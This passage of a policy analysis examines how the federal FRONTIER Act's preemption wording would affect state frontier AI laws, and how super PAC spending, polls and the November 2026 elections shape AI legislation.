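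Bullock had criticized the June draft because nothing clearly required a developer to follow an auditor's recommendations. The July bill only partly solves this. A very large developer must respond to each recommendation within 14 days, and the assessor then gives an opinion on the response, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is required. The draft also protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but the July bill has no section on whistleblowers.

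### "Specifically regulating" development

The June draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Supporters could read this as covering little more than the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock doubts that a court would read it that narrowly.

He begins his argument with the verb phrase "specifically regulating." No existing federal statute uses it, so courts would have to interpret it by comparing it with other wordings. It is narrower than "relating to," which can reach a state law that merely refers to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates," the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which catches only state laws that name the forbidden subject on their face. When a statute's wording falls between those two, courts have often looked at what the state law does. In *National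 Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses, because otherwise a state could regulate any slaughterhouse by rewording its rule as a sales ban.

The draft widened the effect by defining "development" to include training, fine-tuning and the tests a company uses to decide whether a model is ready for release. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That law concerns a product on sale, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court could treat the law as a rule on development. The draft's exemption for "post-deployment activities" would help the state, though Bullock finds it unclear.

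On this reading, the draft would have displaced far more than frontier laws. Bullock lists several laws it would almost certainly have displaced, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013 on disclosing training data, and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office itself named AB 2013 and parts of a California law on watermarks. Bullock suggested a fairer exchange, in which Congress would replace state rules on frontier transparency, incident reports and audits with federal rules on the same subjects.

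### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill broadly follows that suggestion. Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal law takes over, and targets statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Texas and Colorado laws would probably survive, because neither falls mainly within the three areas. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because it is not about catastrophic risk.

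The word "new" is the clause's weakest point because the bill doesn't define it, and deleting it would settle which state laws the clause preempts. If "new" means imposed after Congress acts, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. If it means additional to the federal duties, a state could keep a rule identical to the federal one but not a stricter one. Trahan's summary supports a third reading, in which existing state duties are preempted as well. The verb "enforce" also supports this reading, since a state can enforce only a law it already has. But the summary is not part of the bill, and a judge could give it little weight.

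The part on incident reporting is also broader than its title, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting." The other two areas are tied to "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines in terms of frontier models, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, Section 9(b) might displace that rule, even though the federal bill requires no such report. The exception for general laws would not protect the rule, because it would target an AI developer. The state could still require hospitals to report, because the bill preserves rules on those who use AI. ARI warns that drafting errors could extend the clause to patient and consumer safety laws. A court might read the words more narrowly, since the title and the listed examples, such as stolen weights and loss of control,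 point to frontier models.

States would lose the power to write rules in these areas but keep some power to enforce them. A state attorney general who opted in could receive the federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties, though a suit by the US attorney general would put the state's case on hold. Attorneys general are supposed to opt in according to regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue. If the Under Secretary issued none, developers could argue that states had no valid way to opt in.

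### Three state laws under each proposal

SB 53, the Illinois audit requirement and Idaho's child-safety law on chatbots show how much depends on the wording of the federal bills. Bullock uses the Idaho law, the Conversational AI Safety Act, to illustrate the uncertainty of the June draft.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its duties on developers displaced for three years | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports displaced for good, if "new" covers existing laws; whistleblower rules probably survive | Stricter parts survive; weaker ones give way |
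| Illinois's yearly audits, due from 2028 | Displaced for three years | Displaced for good, on the same reading of "new" | Unclear, because the federal audit is similar |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain; depends on whether companies can comply without retraining | Survives, because the bill protects laws on harm to minors | Probably survives |

The Idaho law is safer from preemption under the July bill than the table shows. The bill preserves state rules on AI use only if they impose no duties on developers for training, testing or release. Its exception for minors has no such condition, so a state could apparently require a developer to change a model's training to protect children.

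Trahan's revision is a form of floor preemption, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so it is weaker than a federal 72-hour rule. Yet it protects whistleblowers, which the July bill does not. It also requires a safety framework from some companies below the federal "large" tier, such as one with $800 million in yearly revenue that has spent only $600 million on AI over three years. A court that compared whole statutes might preempt these protections because of California's slower deadline, while a court that compared one duty at a time would preempt only the deadline. The second method fits the purpose of a floor better, and Trahan could write it into the bill.

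The Illinois audit is harder to classify because the July bill copied much of it. Both require an outside party to check each year whether the developer follows its own framework. If the revision keeps that audit, the two laws would be about equally protective for most developers. The Illinois audit would then survive if the federal bill displaces only "less stringent" state laws, but not if it saves only "more protective" ones. Published descriptions of the revision use both phrases.

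### The case for one national rule

Bullock's strongest argument for a federal law is that states lack the capacity to supervise frontier developers. Illinois's statute gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. It requires only that auditors be competent and follow generally accepted standards, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for developers' business by being lenient. A federal agency could set standards, license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who were too lenient. He adds that the government may soon need such an agency's expertise for much more serious interventions and cannot build it in a few months.

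The argument is persuasive about federal rules but less so about preemption, since Congress could create the agency and leave state laws in force. It also depends on the Commerce Department carrying out the work. Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown little concern about AI safety, and the department has already missed its deadlines under Trump's order. The July bill would not fully use the new powers, because its licensing system applies only to assessments of very large developers. The yearly compliance audit of large developers relies on "demonstrated competence" and accepted practice, much like the Illinois law that Bullock found too vague.

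The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard." Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a broader case at a conference on December 1. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, and warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

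Conflicts of that kind deserve a federal solution, but they are rare among frontier laws. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. These laws have little effect on small businesses because they apply only to companies that train the largest models. Uniform rules would be more valuable if future state laws diverged, for example if one state required a shutdown mechanism that another treated as a security risk.

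The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed. It also covers state AI laws in general, so preempting only three laws that require safety documents from a small number of developers would save far less.

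### The case against it

The most common objection to preemption is that it would freeze rules that states wrote early and expected to improve. Bullock describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as foundations for later ones. States have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so a federal ceiling could keep the standards of 2026 in place while the risks grow. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban. Broadband Breakfast quotes their warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court."

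Supporters can reply that the July bill lets the federal rules change without new legislation, because the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and update them where necessary. But the Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine who must comply. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the agency could not extend the law to them.

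ARI's second objection is that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal duties would start later. If the July bill became law on July 1, 2027, and courts read "new" to include existing state duties, SB 53's safety framework requirement would become unenforceable that day. The federal reporting system would have to open by December 28, and large developers would need frameworks and compliance auditors by July 1, 2028. If Commerce licensed the first assessor that day, very large developers would have until July 2029 to hire one. The duty to publish a report with each new model has no waiting period, but much of that report describes tests under a framework the company would not yet need to have.

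ARI's claim that the audit market will take years to set up is therefore reasonable for the licensed assessments but exaggerates the delay for ordinary audits, which would start about six months after Illinois's. Most leading developers would probably keep their published frameworks during the gap, since they had them before any law required it, but no government could penalize those that didn't. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal one begins.

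The July bill also dropped the June draft's time limit. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, complained at the December conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies to the June draft, and more strongly to the July bill.

A time limit on preemption would change who benefits if Congress does nothing. Under the June draft, the states would have regained their power to regulate after three years unless Congress renewed the ban, and a renewal would have had to get past a filibuster. Under the July bill, the states would have to persuade Congress to repeal the preemption clause to regain that power. According to Broadband Breakfast, however, the June draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. Congress could apply the limit only to preemption, but developers would then be accepting permanent duties in return for temporary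 relief.

Alan Butler, EPIC's director, prefers that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. States would then have little reason to go further, and courts could settle direct conflicts case by case. Developers would face more consistent rules than they do now, but a state could still add another rule the following year.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

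The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, 2026). In July, the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the rest of the June draft, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte told a broadband conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

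By then the two sponsors had begun to diverge. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of "her updated" bill and said that full text would follow (Targeted News Service). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. His reluctance is understandable, because he had accepted federal duties in order to get preemption. A floor would leave developers subject to the federal duties and every stricter state law. It would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal rule, which would have burdened developers little anyway.

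Trahan's position had improved since the summer. In June she needed a Republican partner to get any bill through the Republican-controlled House, but the November 3 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January. Unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends, and she can then introduce the new version in a House her party controls. She already sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee.

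Republicans tried to use the annual defense bill for preemption in 2025, and the fiscal 2027 bill was still unfinished in early December. In their account of the debate over that bill, Lau and colleagues describe AI provisions on chip exports to China but mention no attempt to add preemption. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding the chip restrictions. Negotiators could still insert a preemption clause, but they would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.

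### The votes in January 2027

Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, where their count leaves out three seats. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

| Step for a Democratic bill | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
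| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Even if Democrats won all three missing House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote and pass Trahan's bill with 51 senators, but Trump could veto it. Budget reconciliation would not help much, because the Byrd Rule would probably remove the safety duties and the president must also sign reconciliation bills. A federal floor would preserve the 50 different regimes that Trump complained about in November 2025, so he would probably refuse it unless he got something in return.

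Republicans who want a ceiling face worse odds. With 44 senators, they would need 16 Democrats to end a filibuster, and with 173 House members, they would need 45 Democrats for a majority. Democratic committee chairs could also refuse to bring such a bill to a vote. Congress is therefore less likely to preempt state frontier AI laws in 2027 than it was in 2025, when Republicans held both chambers and the House passed the moratorium as part of its budget bill.

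Federal duties could win four Republican votes in the Senate. Chuck Grassley of Iowa has his own bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed overriding state laws in 2025. But a senator who wants to protect state laws does not necessarily want new federal ones, and others may ask for preemption in exchange for their votes. Trahan could offer a ceiling on one subject, such as the deadline and form of incident reports, and keep a floor for audits and safety frameworks. Developers would then have a single reporting procedure, and Illinois could still require its audits.

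At the December conference, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, while Schruers expected some progress but questioned how much a bill would cover. In the meantime, New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027.

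## Institutions or preferences: lobbying, public opinion and elections

The last section counted the votes a bill needs, on the assumption that filibusters and vetoes decide what becomes law. A rival explanation is that they mostly reflect what politicians, companies and voters already wanted. On this view, California had no frontier AI law in 2024 because its governor and most of its AI companies did not want one, and the Senate removed the moratorium in 2025 because too few people outside the technology industry would defend it.

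### When preferences change and the rules do not

A single veto can't show whether institutions or preferences decide which bills become law, because a veto always expresses somebody's preference. The two explanations predict different results when preferences change but the rules of lawmaking don't. If preferences decide the outcome, laws should change soon after most voters and legislators change their minds. If veto points decide it, little should happen until the people who can block a bill, such as a governor or the last few senators needed to end a filibuster, also change their minds.

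Evidence from the states supports both explanations, veto points and legislators' preferences. Connecticut got a broad AI law only when Governor Lamont was willing to sign one, as the veto-point explanation predicts. In Virginia, however, Democratic legislators shelved AI bills even after Governor Youngkin, who had vetoed one, left office. This suggests that their support was weaker than their earlier vote implied, although fear of losing federal broadband money also played a part.

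The elections of November 2026 set up a larger test of whether institutions or preferences matter more, because they changed who holds power but not the rules of lawmaking. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and, according to Lau and colleagues, gained six governorships and took full control of six more states. How they use this power depends partly on whether they and their voters want rules for frontier developers or mainly want fewer data centers.

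### Super PAC spending

Most of the AI money in the midterms came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces Leading the Future's strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who opposed the industry and supported possible allies in both parties. The other network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI.

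The donor and fundraising figures below come from HR NEWS and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal campaign filings. The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

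| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025, by its own account | $80 million before the election |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

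Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of influence. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarizes a WIRED report that most of those in competitive races lost. The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where two industry-backed committees spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans lost badly across the country in this election, so Graham might have lost regardless of AI-related spending.

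Both networks concentrated on primaries. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept that found they had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The Intercept says they pulled back once they saw how much voters disliked data centers and AI. UA.News instead reports that Leading the Future thought money went further in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI. Focusing on primaries would make sense even for a popular cause, because the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat.

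Public hostility affected some donors. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman canceled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

The money also bought few firm commitments. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. He then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

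But a lobby may not need firm allies if it only wants to stop a bill. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can block or dilute a federal law more easily than supporters can pass one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said similarly that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." His own group's goal, a national framework that overrides state laws, would also need 60 votes.

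### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $8 million against him. He lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

AI money does not explain this result well. Super PACs that favored AI safety spent more than $19 million to support Bores, over twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. But Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which brought the two sides close to even.

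Lasher had other advantages. Jerry Nadler, the district's longtime representative, and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and he had been Hochul's policy director. Bores's chance of winning on prediction markets rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks may therefore have helped him by bringing him national coverage.

The voters also weren't choosing between regulation and none, since Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centers. After winning, he said he would not take his cues from either AI company involved. Transformer concludes that AI was not yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry might not be disastrous. The race may have had more effect on other legislators, who now know that sponsoring a frontier AI bill could bring millions of dollars in attack ads and that the other side may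 spend even more to defend them.

### Polls on SB 1047 and preemption

In 2024, polls of Californians on SB 1047 produced opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 65% in favor and 25% against in early August. Its poll described the bill as requiring safety tests for advanced AI and making developers liable if they failed to take precautions and their models caused a catastrophe. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. Its question mentioned a new state agency, large fines for small start-ups, and the possibility that companies would leave California.

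The institute's question left out the costs, while the Chamber's question emphasized fines that almost no start-up would have faced. Few respondents probably knew much about SB 1047, so both polls mainly measured reactions to the descriptions they gave of the bill. Newsom could not have learned from either poll how many voters would hold a veto against him.

In late 2025, a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, found voters against overriding state AI laws by about three to one. The result is consistent with the broad opposition to the moratorium among governors of both parties. But it is weaker evidence of voters' views on the FRONTIER Act, because voters who dislike a bare ban on state laws might accept one that comes with federal audits and incident reports.

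### What the 56% figure measured

In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. Other surveys asked about the issue's importance differently and found much lower figures. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports most of these other surveys in the table, including a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for. The figure from NBC's October poll comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the Cygnal figure comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

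| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | First whether those positions had any influence, then how much | 33% influenced |
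| TrueDot, most important issue | The main issue in the vote, out of 15 | 3% data centers |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, a Republican pollster | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

TrueDot split its experiment's sample at random, so the 24-point gap between the halves probably comes from the question's wording. Many people will say an issue had some influence when a pollster asks how much it mattered, but say it had none when that option comes first. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but it is hard to see how that could have produced a gap between random halves of the same sample.

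NBC's question also let voters choose as many major factors as they liked. Of those asked, 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran. AI and data centers were well down the list at 56%.

The question combines AI with data centers, so even a perfect measure of importance would not show what voters think about frontier rules. Many people oppose data centers because of their electric bills. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15% for harms from AI. Voters worried about water use, voters worried about AI-designed weapons, and voters who wanted more data centers for the jobs could all have called the issue crucial. Their answers would not have shown whether they wanted Illinois to require audits or Congress to preempt such requirements.

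Opposition to local data centers was strong and crossed party lines. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 local measures decided on election day. In CBS's exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed having a data center nearby. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose one. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to harm society more than help it. Distrust of AI could lead voters to support frontier rules, but votes against nearby data centers are weak evidence that they already do.

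Mills reports that when Cygnal asked in the same poll which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This complicates the poll's 1% figure, since people can want stricter rules for AI without choosing a candidate because of them. It also helps explain why gatekeeping works. A committee chair who holds a frontier AI bill has little to fear from voters who approve of it but care more about prices.

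Members of Congress may now see AI and data centers as a greater political risk than they did before the elections. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI and data centers to be among voters' top three issues. After the elections, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. Such fear could change how members vote on frontier rules, even if most of the voters' anger concerns data centers.

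### Wiener, Fiefia and other winners

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News. His win shows that writing two frontier AI bills did not ruin his career, but it is little evidence that the bills helped him get elected, because he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years, was well known for his housing laws, and ran in a city that reliably elects Democrats. In Congress, he wants independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He will be one of 435 voting members of the House, which has not yet passed such a bill.

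Utah's Doug Fiefia won more decisively. On June 23, the day Bores lost in New York, he unseated state senator Dan McCay in a Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports. Four months earlier, the White House had called his frontier bill, HB 286, "unfixable." Republican primary voters are the most likely to punish a politician for defying Trump, so the margin is good evidence that the dispute did not badly hurt Fiefia. There is little evidence that it helped him, because he had also worked on other issues, including a law he sponsored in his first year as a legislator that requires social media companies to let users take their data to rival services. Voters may also have rejected McCay for reasons unrelated to AI.

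Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado's 8th congressional district may be better evidence of how AI affects votes. He helped write the state's original AI law. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), he made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign. However, the Colorado law addressed discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. Rutinel also ran in a year when Democrats won even in South Carolina, so nobody can say how many votes the AI issue gained him.

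Campaigning against data centers does not clearly explain the Democrats' success either. Reason notes that Democrats whose ads focused on data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Alternatively, the candidates who used such ads may already have been in harder races.

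Changes of position by sitting members of Congress may be more informative than wins by newcomers. Ro Khanna was one of eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, in a letter that dismissed the catastrophic risks it addressed as hypothetical. In 2026 he co-sponsored the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Scott Peters, who signed the same letter, supported the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner. His change is smaller, since opposing a California law is consistent with supporting a federal one that preempts state laws. Neither man's new position has produced a law yet, which fits the veto-point explanation, although a few months is a short time for Congress.

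### What the companies wanted in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and in the summer of 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or in Europe. Meta created super PACs that year to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

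By September 2026, all four companies had signed the White House's voluntary accord, which calls for an outside auditor, but the industry continued to resist some compulsory rules. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the June draft because of its "aggressive auditing regime," which it said could expose trade secrets. A trade group's statement is only a rough guide to any one member's view, but this one suggests that companies that accept audits in a voluntary accord may still oppose them in a statute.

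The donations suggest a continuing split over how strict the rules should be. Anthropic helped fund Public First, while Brockman was among Leading the Future's largest donors. He gave as an individual, and the objections from OpenAI's employees show that he did not speak for everyone at the company. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, doubts that industry leaders who ask for regulation want much of it. He expects them to support candidates in both parties to keep the rules light.

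Weaker bills explain part of the change since 2024. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, so Anthropic could support it more easily. But weaker bills can't explain all of it, because the accord's commitment to an external auditor goes beyond anything in SB 53.

New risks probably account for some of the rest. In 2024, both sides were arguing about dangers that few people could point to in practice. By 2026, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks, and companies had a clearer reason to want common safety rules. A developer that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and a serious accident at one company could bring harsh restrictions on all of them.

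Companies also face different consequences now when a bill fails. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers avoided any new duties. If Congress rejects a federal bill, they will still have to follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even a company that dislikes regulation as much as it did in 2024 could therefore prefer a moderately strict federal law, as long as that law preempts the state ones.

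Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act could help distinguish these motives, because it would keep the federal duties but leave stricter state laws in force. A company that mainly fears new risks would have reason to support the revised bill. One that mainly wants relief from state laws would gain little and would do better to ask its Senate allies to filibuster the bill.
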